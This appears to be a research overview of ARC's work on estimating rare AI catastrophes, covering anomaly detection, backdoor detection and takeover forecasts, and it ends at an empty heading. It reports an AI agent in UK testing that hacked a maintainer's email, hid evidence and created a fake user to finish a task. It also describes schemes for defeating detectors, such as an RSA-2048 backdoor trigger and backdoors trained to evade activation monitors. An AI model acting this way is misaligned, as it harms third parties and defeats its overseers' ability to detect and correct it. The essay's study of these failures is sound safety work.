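A year earlier, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), a paper by Anthropic researchers, had shown how to extrapolate from a small test to a larger deployment. The method gives each query a probability of producing the bad behavior, even if the query didn't produce it in the test, and tracks how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries. Suppose the highest probability is 10⁻⁸ among 100 queries and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000. The exponent has halved, from −8 to −4. If it keeps halving with each tenfold increase in queries, the highest probability will be 10⁻² among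 10,000 queries and 10⁻¹ among 100,000. The rule comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with events such as record floods.

Jones and colleagues fitted the trend to the ten highest probabilities in each test. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten. Across all their test sizes, 72% were that close, and 34% were underestimates. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries underestimated 72% of the time. The forecasts assume that users will send the same kinds of queries as the testers did, so they would miss a trigger unlike any of the test queries.

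A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so a single query can also produce harmful answers very rarely. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to several models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely next word. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

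Angell and colleagues estimated such probabilities by applying importance sampling to the answers. They altered a model's activations to make an unsafe version, sampled from that version, and reweighted each answer by how likely the original model was to write it. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴. They also found that harmless rewording of a request could change the probability by several orders of magnitude. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, avoid the need for an unsafe version by sampling from the original model and devoting more of the computation to partial answers that seem to be heading toward the rare event.

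OpenAI has the advantage of access to real conversations. In its *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), researchers remove the old model's reply from recent ChatGPT conversations and have a new model write one. They analyzed about 1.3 million conversations and, for GPT-5.4 Thinking, recorded predictions for 20 kinds of bad behavior before its release. Across the releases they studied, the typical prediction was off by a factor of 1.5, though some errors were much larger. The method also makes tests harder for models to recognize. GPT-5.2 labeled 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and nearly all of the traditional tests. But OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behavior that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages.

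Estimates of rare outputs can depend as much on the inputs as on the model. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated how often various models would respond with at least 20,000 tokens to random prompts assembled from a small model's vocabulary. Their estimates were about 1.3% for GPT-5.4 and 0.03% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, each at a high reasoning setting. For some open models, drawing the prompts from a different vocabulary changed the estimates by up to a factor of 100. Eshra and colleagues warn against reading any of these numbers as rates in actual use.

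### Matolcsi's objections

Matolcsi's main worry in 2025 was that low probability estimation might not work. At the time, ARC had Wu and Hilton's experiments and a mathematical result for a toy setting. Matolcsi had done most of the work on that result and did not think it would apply to real models. ARC has since estimated the probabilities of rare events in random MLPs much more accurately than sampling can, but it has no comparable result for a transformer.

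He illustrates the gap with a question about ChatGPT. If the prompt is ten random words from a dictionary, what is the probability that the model writes at least 100 words and ends with "I want to kill you"? A story could reach that ending in countless unlikely ways, and he couldn't see how anyone would add up their probabilities. If the model can search the web, the probability also depends on what it finds.

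Another objection is that properties of real inputs may be correlated in ways that can't be determined from the model's weights alone. Suppose an analysis shows that a model behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind. In a sample of 10,000 prompts, each property appears only twice. Treating them as independent gives a probability of (2/10,000)³, or about 10⁻¹¹, for all three together. But people who write unkind prompts may also tend to write untrue ones, which would make the combination more likely.

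ARC replied that its estimates only have to reflect what the model has learned, not be accurate in an absolute sense. If the model has learned that unkindness and untruthfulness go together, the analysis should find this in the weights. Matolcsi considers this a reasonable standard for catching a scheming model, but not for predicting ordinary misbehavior, because a model probably hasn't learned how often strange prompts will make it misbehave.

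He also found the standard hard to define. It could refer to probabilities that training has implicitly built into the weights, but after a year of trying to understand the idea at ARC, he still couldn't explain what that would mean for the ChatGPT question. Or it could refer to a scheming model's own estimate of how likely its signal to act is to appear. Extracting that estimate would be very useful, but this is essentially the old problem of eliciting latent knowledge, and he doubts that methods for estimating probabilities would help.

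A scheming model could also choose a signal that defeats the estimate. In an example that Matolcsi credits to Christiano, the model behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is extremely hard to factor. The model can easily check the factors by multiplying them. But testers who don't know the factors could include them in a set of test inputs only by luck, with a probability below 10⁻³⁰⁰, so even a perfect estimate of the risk on those inputs would be practically zero. ARC acknowledged that such cases would need a more sophisticated form of low probability estimation or a different method. Matolcsi knew of no proposal for the more sophisticated form.

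Matolcsi was more hopeful about using rough estimates to improve training, with much simpler tools than the ones ARC has in mind.

### Deciding what counts as a catastrophe

Wu and Hilton could tell whether a rare event had happened by looking at one token. A catastrophe is much harder to define this way. An AI system's proposal for an engineering project, for example, may look harmless, and the damage may depend on what people build from it years later.

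ARC's plan therefore needs a catastrophe detector, a program that checks whether an output would cause large-scale harm. The detector must have a reasonable chance of catching any catastrophe, and it must be possible to build a useful AI system that almost never sets it off. ARC admits it doesn't know how to build such a detector. The two requirements conflict because a detector that flagged every output it couldn't interpret would catch more catastrophes but also flag much of a capable system's useful work.

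ARC thinks the detector can miss most catastrophes and still be useful. A model that tampers with cameras might fool the detector almost every time but get caught once in a trillion attempts. An accurate estimator would measure that probability, and developers could train the model to reduce it. But the estimator would have to work at probabilities far lower than any method has reached on a language model.

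A commenter on ARC's proposal suggested that if the detector is just a weaker, trusted AI model that reads each output once, a developer could solve most of the same problems by running it on every output during normal use and blocking whatever it flags. ARC's proposal assumes that the detector takes too much computation for this. The case for estimating the detector's verdicts is therefore strongest when each check takes a lot of time and computation, such as a long investigation in which the weaker model questions the stronger one and runs experiments to test its answers.

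## Using the estimates to detect and correct bad behavior

If ARC learned to explain trained models, developers could use the explanations to predict how a model would behave on new kinds of input and to flag outputs that the model produced in an abnormal way. They could also train the model to lower its estimated chance of causing a catastrophe. ARC can't yet do any of this with a real model, but it has described each use in enough detail to show what that use would require and how it could fail.

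### Predicting failures on new inputs

To predict the effect of a distribution shift, a developer needs an explanation of why the model is accurate in training and a description of the new inputs. An estimator would use these to calculate the model's accuracy on the new inputs. Christiano's example is a model that gives truthful answers only when it classifies an input as coming from training.

Suppose the model believes this on 99.9% of training inputs. It answers truthfully 99% of the time when it does and 20% of the time when it doesn't. Its accuracy in training is

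0.999 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.20 ≈ 98.9%.

A model that tries to be truthful everywhere could have the same score. But if only a tenth of inputs look like training once the model is in use, its accuracy falls to

0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.20 ≈ 28%.

A mechanistic explanation could reveal this in advance. This model computes true answers using the activations that represent the belief about training, so a full explanation has to include them. The developer could then estimate how often they would be active on the new inputs.

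The prediction fails if the explanation leaves the belief out, and a check on training data might not catch the omission. An explanation that treated the belief as always present would give an accuracy of 99.0% for both the training data, where that is almost exactly right, and the new inputs. ARC's current plan for advice that covers the whole network might avoid this mistake, but the developer would still need to know how often the new inputs will resemble the training data.

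### Flagging outputs with an abnormal cause

Mechanistic anomaly detection checks one output at a time. The idea comes from ARC's work on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) and its example of the hacked camera. In the version in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a model predicts what several cameras in a vault will show, and its owner wants to know whether a diamond will really stay there. The method has three steps:

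1. Collect situations in which the diamond appears on camera and is really in the vault.
2. Find an explanation, in terms of the model's weights, for why it predicts that the diamond will appear.
3. When the model makes the same prediction in a new situation, check whether the same explanation accounts for it.

The usual explanation might be that the cameras pick up light from a stable arrangement of atoms. That explanation no longer applies if a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two video frames, because the atoms change even though the picture stays the same. It also doesn't apply if the robber tampers with the cameras, because they no longer record light from the diamond.

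ARC hopes the same method would catch a deceptive model. In its example, a model that wants to produce paperclips predicts videos accurately in training to survive, then later gives false predictions to help a robot rebellion. In training, its answers vary because its beliefs about the world vary, while its decision to be honest stays the same, but during the rebellion they vary with its strategy. If a detector picked up the difference, developers could shut the model down and retrain it on the input that exposed it. This wouldn't be enough if the shutdown could cause a catastrophe, or if nobody could work out what the model should have done.

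A real model would have many reasons to predict that the diamond will appear, and tampering might have a small probability even in the training data. ARC therefore proposes setting a limit, ε, that is higher than the total probability of the bad reasons. Suppose the diamond appears in training because nobody tries to steal it (95%), because a defense stops a robber (4.99%) or because someone tampers with the cameras (0.01%), and ε is 0.1%. The detector may ignore any set of reasons whose total probability is less than 0.1%, and it flags an output if the remaining reasons can't explain it. It therefore flags a prediction that depends on tampering but accepts one that depends on stopping a robber, because the defense is too probable to ignore.

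But if successful defenses made up only 0.05% of the training examples, the detector could ignore those too, and it would treat a clever new defense like tampering. The result also depends on how finely the explanation divides the reasons. If it listed thousands of equally common ways for a diamond to stay put, each would fall below the limit, and the detector would flag every output.

ARC recognized the problem with new defenses and suggested adding another sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. When the diamond is safe, that one fact explains both readings, whereas a robber has to fake each reading separately. A detector could look for a common cause of the two readings, and accept a new defense because the defense also works by keeping the diamond in place. ARC mostly set this idea aside until it had a better account of explanations.

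### What experiments have found

Researchers have tested detectors that use simpler information about a model than ARC's kind of explanation. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, trained "quirky" language models that answer as accurately as possible when a prompt begins with "Alice" but follow a fixed, unreliable rule when it begins with "Bob." A detector learns from Alice examples and has to recognize when the model is behaving like Bob. The standard score, AUROC, is the chance that the detector rates a random Bob example as more suspicious than a random Alice example, so guessing scores 0.5. EleutherAI's *MAD research update* reported an average of 0.95 for a simple technique.

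A detector could have achieved this by noticing the name. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) therefore used 16 names of each kind and tested the detectors on names and questions they hadn't seen. This usually made detection harder. A standard method that measures how far a model's activations are from their usual values averaged 0.82 on Mistral 7B and 0.74 on the more capable Llama 3.1 8B. The best detectors were nearly perfect on arithmetic. But the detectors averaged only 0.53 on judging the sentiment of a text, even though Llama had clearly learned the Bob behavior on that task.

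EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* called the Llama results discouraging because a model could evidently develop important anomalous behavior that these methods would miss, and the group made the work a lower priority. It had also tried detectors that estimate how changes to a model's internal activations would affect its output, which is closer to ARC's interest in causes. According to its *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update*, these did not consistently beat detectors that use only the activations.

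ARC argues that the simpler detectors should fall short. *Heuristic Arguments*, a talk on its approach, points out that they treat all directions of change in the activations as equally important, though some affect the model's behavior much more than others. They can also miss unusual combinations. In the earlier example, neurons A, B and C are normally never all active together. If all three became active, a detector based on averages and covariances would miss it, but the product of the three activations would reveal it, because that product is normally zero. ARC wants to find such features by explaining the model, and then look for outliers in their values.

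*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) got much better results with a different approach. The method makes many small random changes to a model's weights and tracks the loss on each example. The losses on two pictures of airplanes tend to rise and fall together if both depend on the part of the network that recognizes wings. The loss moves differently on a picture that the model calls an airplane only because it contains a planted checkerboard pattern. The detector flags outputs whose losses correlate poorly with those of a small set of trusted examples.

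They tested this on language models with backdoors, which make a model misbehave when a secret trigger appears in the input. The scores for Gemma 2 2B, a small model, were as follows:

| Trigger | Best activation-based detector | Keenan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A tag in the prompt, after 1,024 training examples | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| The same tag, after 4,096 examples | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| A biography implying that the user is a software engineer | 0.761 | 0.982 |
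| A backdoor trained to be hard to see in the activations | 0.910 | 1.000 |

These are strong results, including on a trigger that the model has to infer from context. But the hidden backdoor in the last row was trained to evade detectors that examine activations, not this one. The method also requires trusted examples in which the model's internal process is normal, not just its output. It uses more computation than the alternatives, so Keenan and colleagues suggest using it to confirm alarms from a monitor that uses less. Even a detector with a high score would raise mostly false alarms if real anomalies were very rare.

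### When detection is possible in theory

ARC has also studied backdoors mathematically. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, define a game about functions that answer 0 or 1:

1. An attacker chooses an original function and an input distribution.
2. Chance picks a trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker produces an altered function that gives a different answer on the trigger, but disagrees with the original on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
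4. A defender receives either the original function with a random input, or the altered function with the trigger, and has to tell which.

The defender has a chance because the trigger is random. If the attacker could choose both functions after seeing the trigger, the two cases could look exactly alike.

A defender with unlimited computing time can win almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1/d, but not otherwise. Here d is the VC dimension of the class of functions the attacker can choose from, which measures how flexible the class is. It is the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can assign every possible combination of answers.

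The defender wins by learning a replacement function from a sample of the given function's answers, then checking whether the two functions agree on the suspicious input. Suppose d is 100 and ε is one in a million. A sample of 200,000 inputs has an 82% chance of missing every altered answer, and is large enough for the replacement to be wrong on at most about 0.05% of inputs. The defender can almost always recover the original answer by repeating this with new samples and taking a majority vote.

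A defender with realistic computing time can still win for any class of functions that a computer can learn efficiently. But under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker who can use any circuit of moderate size can scramble the circuit to hide the change, so no efficient defender can do much better than guessing. In general, the defender can detect a change when the functions are simple enough that an altered one looks strange and the attacker can't hide the alteration.

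Christiano and colleagues also found that, for decision trees, looking inside the function is much faster than learning a replacement. A decision tree computes its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions about the bits of its input. In a tree with 1,000 possible endpoints, a uniformly random input has less than a one in a million chance of leading to 30 or more questions. If the attacker may change the answer on at most one in 2⁶⁰ inputs, either the original tree or the altered one must use at least 30 questions on the trigger. The original almost certainly uses fewer, so the defender can count the questions to tell whether the tree was altered.

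The same idea doesn't transfer easily to logical formulas. Thomas Read found a formula with a backdoor on a single input. On random inputs, every gate in the formula receives each possible combination of values at least an eighth of the time. A defender who looked for rare combinations at individual gates would find none, and might have to rewrite the formula before looking.

The game differs from the problem ARC cares about because a deceptive model's trigger would arise from its training, not from a random draw. Learning a replacement is also a doubtful defense, since a similar learning process produced the deception. Christiano and colleagues have more hope for methods that look for the mechanism a model uses to detect that it is in training, but they have few examples. The defender of a real model would have the advantage of a full record of its training. In their cryptographic construction,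 a defender with the secret key used to build the altered circuit could easily find the trigger.

### Matolcsi's doubts about anomaly detection

Matolcsi's 2025 objections concern what should count as normal. Suppose a robber attacks the vault with a swarm of nanobots, which never appeared in training, and the AI saves the diamond by building its own swarm. He doubts that any method could accept this as the usual reason the diamond is safe and still reject tampering. He suspects that even an unfamiliar type of drill would cause a false alarm. Others at ARC agreed that false alarms would happen, but expected only more outlandish cases to cause them.

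ARC's earlier answer was that flagging everything unfamiliar for people to review may be an acceptable way to catch deception. How well this works depends on how often alarms occur and whether people can judge what they see. In the discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, an ARC researcher listed false positives among the objections that worried them most.

Matolcsi also argues that a scheming model might betray its developers for the same reason it had always behaved well, namely that each action helped it gain power. Defining "the usual reason" broadly would miss the betrayal, but defining it narrowly would bring back the false alarms. ARC's distinction between a fixed decision to be honest and a changing strategy is a possible answer. But Matolcsi notes that the model might already have been causing small, unnoticed harms in training, in which case its strategy would have varied there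 too.

ARC also proposed that developers ask the predictor about partial plans and look for contradictions, because half-finished tampering tends to look inconsistent. If an AI plans to tamper with two cameras and a developer removes half of the plan's actions, one camera may show the diamond and the other an empty vault. Removing half of an honest plan might let a robber steal the diamond, but both cameras would then show that it was gone.

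Matolcsi thought this was clever but saw several problems. If an AI hired people to do all the tampering, removing one action might cancel the whole scheme without producing a contradiction. An honest AI could also look guilty. If it were protecting both cameras from a robber, removing half of its actions would let the robber tamper with one. ARC acknowledged this weakness and had no solution. Matolcsi was also unsure what the proposal had to do with ARC's explanations, since a developer could try removing actions without them.

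To avoid arguing about what is normal, ARC often assumes that developers have a slow model they trust. The detector has to flag when a faster, untrusted model would give a different answer, without running the slow one. Matolcsi agrees that this makes the question precise but doesn't see how it helps answer it. In chess, for example, the slow model could be a search through every possible game and the fast one a strong chess program. They may often choose the same move, but he can't imagine matching the program's neurons to steps in the search.

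In the Alignment Research Center's June 2026 post, Winer writes that anomaly detection, if it worked, would solve both deceptive alignment and reward hacking, in which a model gets high scores by cheating. But he can't explain how it would work and doesn't think anyone else at ARC can either. Many of his colleagues are still optimistic, but ARC has mostly set the idea aside for now while it works on explaining why models do well.

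### Training against the estimated risk

Developers could also use an estimate to change the model. They would need an input distribution and a catastrophe detector. If the detector is a neural network, they can attach it to the model to form one larger network that outputs 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise. This network's average output over the input distribution is the probability of catastrophe.

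The simplest method the Alignment Research Center describes is to approximate the activations in each layer by a Gaussian, as covariance propagation does. If this gives the detector's final score a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a score above 5 counts as a catastrophe, the estimated probability of a catastrophe is about 3 × 10⁻⁷. Lowering the mean by 0.1 reduces that probability by about 40%. We can use calculus to find how each weight affects the mean and standard deviation, and therefore the estimate, so we can use gradient descent to lower the estimate.

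ARC would combine this with red teaming, in which people look for inputs that make a model misbehave. The red team could choose the mean and covariance of a distribution of inputs to maximize the estimated risk, instead of looking for one bad input. Developers would then train the model to lower the risk on that distribution, even if nobody had found an input that caused a catastrophe.

Training could lower the estimate without lowering the risk, even without any intention to deceive. Suppose a catastrophe requires two features to be active together. Each is active on 1% of inputs and they are independent, so the true risk is 0.01%. Training then makes each feature active on only 0.5% of inputs, but both are now active on the same inputs. An estimator that still assumes independence would put the risk at 0.0025%, a quarter of the original risk. The true risk would be 0.5%, which is 50 times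 higher than before.

A thousand test runs would include about five catastrophes, so sampling would expose this mistake, but it would miss an equally large error in the estimate of a one-in-a-billion risk.

Winer proposes updating the advice whenever training changes the model. In this example, the advice would record that the two features had become linked, the estimate would rise to 0.5%, and training would push the model back. He thinks this could produce an overseer with all the model's knowledge. He expects developers, for economic reasons, to use the overseer to align an ordinary neural network and then deploy that network. All of this depends on complete advice, which ARC can't yet supply.

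A perfect estimator wouldn't be enough if the model could fool the catastrophe detector. A commenter in *Do you think that catastrophe detectors will be large neural networks?* points out that the estimator and the detector both have to be robust. Otherwise, training could favor harmful plans that the detector misses, and the estimator would correctly give those plans a very low probability of triggering the detector.

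Winer describes a similar difficulty in deciding what to reward. He favors an AI that keeps its user safe, helps the user learn about the world, and leaves hard questions to the user's later judgment. But the AI could then earn reward by influencing that judgment instead of improving anything. Anomaly detection, if it worked, might help distinguish a world that is good from one that only looks good.

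### Describing the inputs a model will meet

ARC's best algorithms assume that the input distribution has a simple formula, but Winer wants to handle distributions like "plausible inputs for GPT-6." As in the earlier example with a Gaussian of unknown mean, he would assume a general form for the distribution, use real inputs only to estimate its parameters, and then calculate the model's average behavior. For realistic inputs, he suggests the form could be a diffusion model, a neural network that turns random noise into realistic data. If the matching sampling principle is true, he expects this approach to need less computation and fewer samples than running the model on every sample and averaging the results.

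Rare inputs are a problem for this plan. If a trigger occurs in one in a billion conversations, a sample of a million will probably not include it, so its estimated frequency will depend on the general form the developer assumed. That could work for a trigger that combines common elements in an ordinary way, but is much less likely to work for something new, such as the news from 2032 in Hilton's example. Developers could avoid the question by using a red team's method of generating inputs as the distribution, but the estimate would then be the chance that the red team finds a catastrophe, not the chance that one occurs in use.

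If ARC uses a neural network to describe the inputs, it also has to explain that network. In the discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, one participant argued that this leaves ARC with the same problem, because the network that generates the inputs has also learned from real data. Another replied that this might add little extra work if ARC could explain a network efficiently while training it, but agreed that the explanation would still have to deal with facts learned from the world.

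A researcher who had returned to ARC wrote in 2026 that once the group could explain networks in purely computational settings, it could test its ideas about real data fairly quickly. Winer is also hopeful, writing that within a few months ARC went from not knowing how to approach the problem to having a series of well-defined technical questions. The questions still require too much background to hand to outside researchers, and ARC hasn't gotten around to them.

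## The odds, the timetable and the alternatives

Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of finishing this work before AI outgrows human control. In *Returning to ARC*, he writes that ARC would have to find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, extend the method to models that have learned from real-world data, and use the explanations to answer questions that sampling cannot. It would also have to do this before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers obsolete.

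Christiano applies such an explanation to a chess program. If the program had decided to lose a particular game, its estimated chance of winning would drop, because the explanation has to include whatever makes the program play well. This would happen even though the explanation would never state whether the program is trying to win. For a more dangerous model, a developer could estimate the probability that investigating some incident would reveal something horribly wrong. Christiano expects that probability to spike when the model starts trying to take over, unless the model could hide the takeover even from investigators.

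### Two bets

ARC is betting that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which Christiano calls philosophically bold but very likely true. ARC is also betting that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it. Christiano considers this second bet much riskier and gives it less than even odds.

The riskier bet is about how the computation needed to explain a network grows with the computation needed to train it. If explaining a network always took five times as much computation as training it, explaining a language model would be expensive but possible. If the explanation time grew with the square of the training time instead, a network that trains in 10 hours would take 100 hours to explain, and one that trains in a million hours would take a trillion.

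Christiano's evidence is that mathematicians have found thousands of interesting phenomena by hand and reliably explained them the same way. Gradient descent now finds much more complicated phenomena, and he hopes it can find their explanations too. The precedent is loose because some explanations came long after the discoveries. Chebyshev's bias among the primes, for example, took decades to explain.

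If "very likely" means 90% and "less than even" means 40%, the chance that both of ARC's bets are right is 36%. A 10% chance of success overall then implies that ARC has only a 28% chance of succeeding even if both bets are right. On these numbers, the deadline and the remaining technical problems are a bigger obstacle than either bet.

ARC may find out fairly soon if it is wrong. In July 2026, Christiano saw a significant probability that a failure would become apparent within six to twelve months, or between January and July 2027. ARC is prepared to give up on any method that doesn't scale as well as training does. Christiano also suggested a test on a chess program's network for scoring positions. He thinks that if ARC could explain why those scores help predict the winner when both sides move at random, it would be perhaps halfway to explaining a language model.

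A footnote to *Returning to ARC* states ARC's belief that mechanistic estimates improve faster than the best empirical method on every problem. Because the claim covers every problem, the counterexample that ARC reported on December 4 counts heavily against it.

### What the numbers imply together

Christiano estimates that ARC's work over the next few years will reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%.

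This seems small given that Christiano thinks success would cut the risk by a lot. If the whole reduction came from the 10% of cases in which ARC succeeds, success would lower the risk by an average of only 4 percentage points, from 20% to 16%. The numbers make more sense if somebody might have succeeded even without ARC's present work. Suppose success would halve the risk, and its probability is 10% with this work and 6% without it. The work then adds 4 percentage points to the chance of a 10-point reduction, which lowers the risk by 0.4 points on average. Christiano's total also includes some smaller benefits, so full success must account for slightly less than 0.4 points.

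A reduction of 0.4 percentage points would still be a lot for such a small group. Reducing the risk of extinction by a tenth of a point would save eight million lives in expectation, and this reduction is four times as large, although a takeover might not kill everyone. But all the inputs are guesses by the person who runs ARC.

In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda finding explanations*, Matolcsi wrote in 2025 that ARC's researchers usually gave their ambitious plans a 10–20% chance. He agreed that the project would clearly be worth working on at those odds, but his own estimate was much lower. If the chance were 1%, and everything else in the example shrank in proportion, the project would reduce risk by 0.04 points. Matolcsi did think ARC had a decent chance of stumbling on a useful technique along the way, as interpretability researchers did with sparse autoencoders.

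### Christiano's warnings in November

In November 2026 Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures, an annual series in Toronto hosted by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. He opened by saying there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By his definition, quoted in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), AI systems with goals of their own would be in charge, and anyone who wanted to stop them, including the US president, would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. He hoped governments would slow development, but thought the risk would be exceptionally high even then.

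One of his examples came from the UK AI Security Institute's testing of Claude. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that an agent working on an assigned challenge posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When people got in the way, the agent hid evidence of what it had done and created a fake user to persuade them that its request was reasonable. It also hacked the email of the person who maintained the code. The agent did all this to complete the challenge, which fits Christiano's view that a takeover could begin as a way to get a high score.

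Christiano gave more specific odds in an interview that Patel published on November 16. Without a slowdown, he sees about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year. He puts the risk of a takeover in that year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers take no precautions that would slow them down much. If nearly all of that higher risk comes from superintelligence, he must think that superintelligence built without such precautions would have a more than 30% chance of leading to a takeover.

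Christiano's main short-term worry is that AI is increasingly automating its own development. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him as saying this could rapidly increase the amount and quality of work going into AI research. Slowing down partway through would be damaging, partly because someone could steal the models or the methods for building them. He therefore wants the labs to pause progress on algorithms until they can protect both. He gives no single current approach better than even odds of controlling superintelligence, and the hope is that AI systems will work out a solution as they improve.

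These forecasts leave ARC very little time. In his June post for ARC, Winer wrote that it wouldn't be able to test its ideas about what a model should be aligned to "for years." If superintelligence arrives within a year, ARC will not get to test them without help.

The forecasts also complicate the July calculation. Reducing a 50% risk by 2% of its value would lower it by one percentage point, more than double the earlier figure. That is probably too high, because unfinished methods can't make a system built in 2027 safer. If ARC has no chance in the third of cases where superintelligence arrives within a year, its 10% chance falls to about 7%, unless Christiano had already allowed for this in July.

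### Where others disagree

Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, expects progress to take longer. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gives about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AIs more competent than any human expert. His median date for full automation is 2040, which would give ARC roughly fourteen years. Daniel Kokotajlo, who debated him, puts that chance above 50% and expects superintelligence in 2027. The two agreed that their probabilities don't differ hugely and that society needs a realistic plan in either case.

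Other critics think Christiano is too optimistic in giving existing methods only a 20–30% chance of breaking down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. A commenter on *Returning to ARC* replied that these methods are mostly more reinforcement learning and manual adjustment of rewards, and that none of those in use has a chance of working on much stronger systems. As far as the commenter could tell, recent cybersecurity incidents had occurred at similar rates in all the leading models, even though their developers had invested very different amounts in alignment.

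Christiano answered that by "break down" he means that developers can no longer get competitive work out of an AI without it taking over. He thinks they could push existing methods much harder than they do now. He concedes that this is one of the main arguments against working on a project like ARC. Even if existing methods can work, he thinks the danger that developers will apply them badly is large enough that technical people should, by default, work on reducing it.

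Another commenter doubted that a complete explanation of a model would settle whether it was aligned, because following an instruction literally may be helpful or negligent, depending on what the person wanted and on facts that are not in the model's weights. Christiano acknowledges part of this problem. ARC is now working on questions with precise definitions, and he expects its next stage to involve observable events that are still easy to define. The hardest case is a property such as whether a diamond is really present, which ARC would have to identify as the cause of what the cameras show. He has some ideas about how to do this but says they are far from complete.

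A third reader worried that ARC's success could speed up AI. Someone with a greatly compressed explanation of how a model performs a cognitive task might build a more efficient model that does the same thing. Any added risk from this would have to be subtracted from Christiano's estimate of the reduction in risk.

### When AI does the mathematics

AI systems could do much of ARC's research. Its researchers already use AI extensively, and in July the group advertised for an automation lead to build better tools, secure access to models and computing power, and automate its work as quickly as possible. In the ARC post, Winer calls the work on estimators "extremely parallelizable." He imagines one academic extending it from MLPs to transformers while another works on general-purpose computers. ARC could divide the same work among AI agents, because each problem has a clear standard of success,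 which is that the estimator matches sampling.

In September 2026, OpenAI used such agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. *Mathematicians Can't Make Sense of How OpenAI's Agents Solved* (Landymore, 2026) reports that 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours. The total, 880,000 agent-hours, is about as many hours as 440 people work in a year.

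In November Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, which also proved the assumption in Winer's example about prime factors. A simple heuristic argument had already supported that assumption.

The proof was much longer than the heuristic argument. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, reports that Anthropic used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean to 76,000. At ten seconds a line, one person would need about 24 years of full-time work to read the original and five weeks to read the short version. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard, quoted by Landymore, says it has been difficult to extract any human understanding from the Navier–Stokes proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thinks it could help the field after "some serious re-writing."

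This is less of a problem for ARC than for most mathematicians, since ARC never expected people to understand its explanations of large networks. If an AI system wrote an incomprehensible estimator for the average output of a network, ARC could check it by running the network billions of times and comparing the results. But ARC couldn't run the network enough times to check an estimate for a catastrophe with a probability of 10⁻³⁰. It would have to rely on a proof, on the estimator's record with more common events, or on the AI system that wrote the estimator. A proof checker can confirm that a theorem is true, but people still have to decide whether it is the theorem they need for safety.

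ARC's least developed problems are also the hardest to hand over to AI. For instance, an AI system can't be scored on finding the right definition of "mechanistic." Christiano worries that AI's conceptual research may remain "slop" that looks good in the short term, and that people may be slow to understand AI solutions in unfamiliar areas. AI progress that could finish the estimators in weeks may therefore bring the deadline closer without helping much with the rest of the plan.

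It is also changing what human mathematicians want to do. *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a post by an academic mathematician, describes senior colleagues leaving for AI labs, some without having spent five minutes thinking about the risk of extinction. The writer mainly hopes to persuade such people not to speed AI up. One reply recommends pitching them on ARC. Another warns that many of the field's mathematical problems are either ill-defined or too hard. ARC's random-network problems are well defined and tractable, but they may also be the first that AI systems solve.

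### A formula for when chatbots turn bad

Two physicists at George Washington University, Neil Johnson and Frank Yingjie Huo, have proposed a much simpler kind of prediction. On October 8, 2026, they published a formula in the journal *Patterns* for when a chatbot switches from helpful answers to potentially harmful ones. Live Science's *Simple math can predict when AI is about to go rogue* explains that the order of a user's prompts can drastically change a chatbot's answers and push it past a tipping point. The formula tracks an internal "compass needle" and is meant to warn of a bad answer before it appears. Johnson considers existing safeguards insufficient, including content filters.

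The physicists' formula and ARC's estimators serve different purposes. If the formula showed that a conversation was two prompts away from a tipping point, the chatbot's operator could step in without knowing how often other conversations go wrong. ARC wants to know how often a model goes wrong across all the inputs it will receive. To calculate that rate from the formula, a developer would also need to know how often users enter the sequences of prompts that lead to a tipping point.

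Johnson and Huo say their formula works for certain chatbots similar to ChatGPT. ARC can't yet make a comparable claim about any language model. But predicting a switch to harmful answers is easier than predicting a catastrophe. A scheming model might keep giving helpful answers until it was ready to act, so a warning based on the quality of its answers could come too late. ARC's approach is meant for that case, though it may never work on trained models.

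### Tsimerman's case for mathematics

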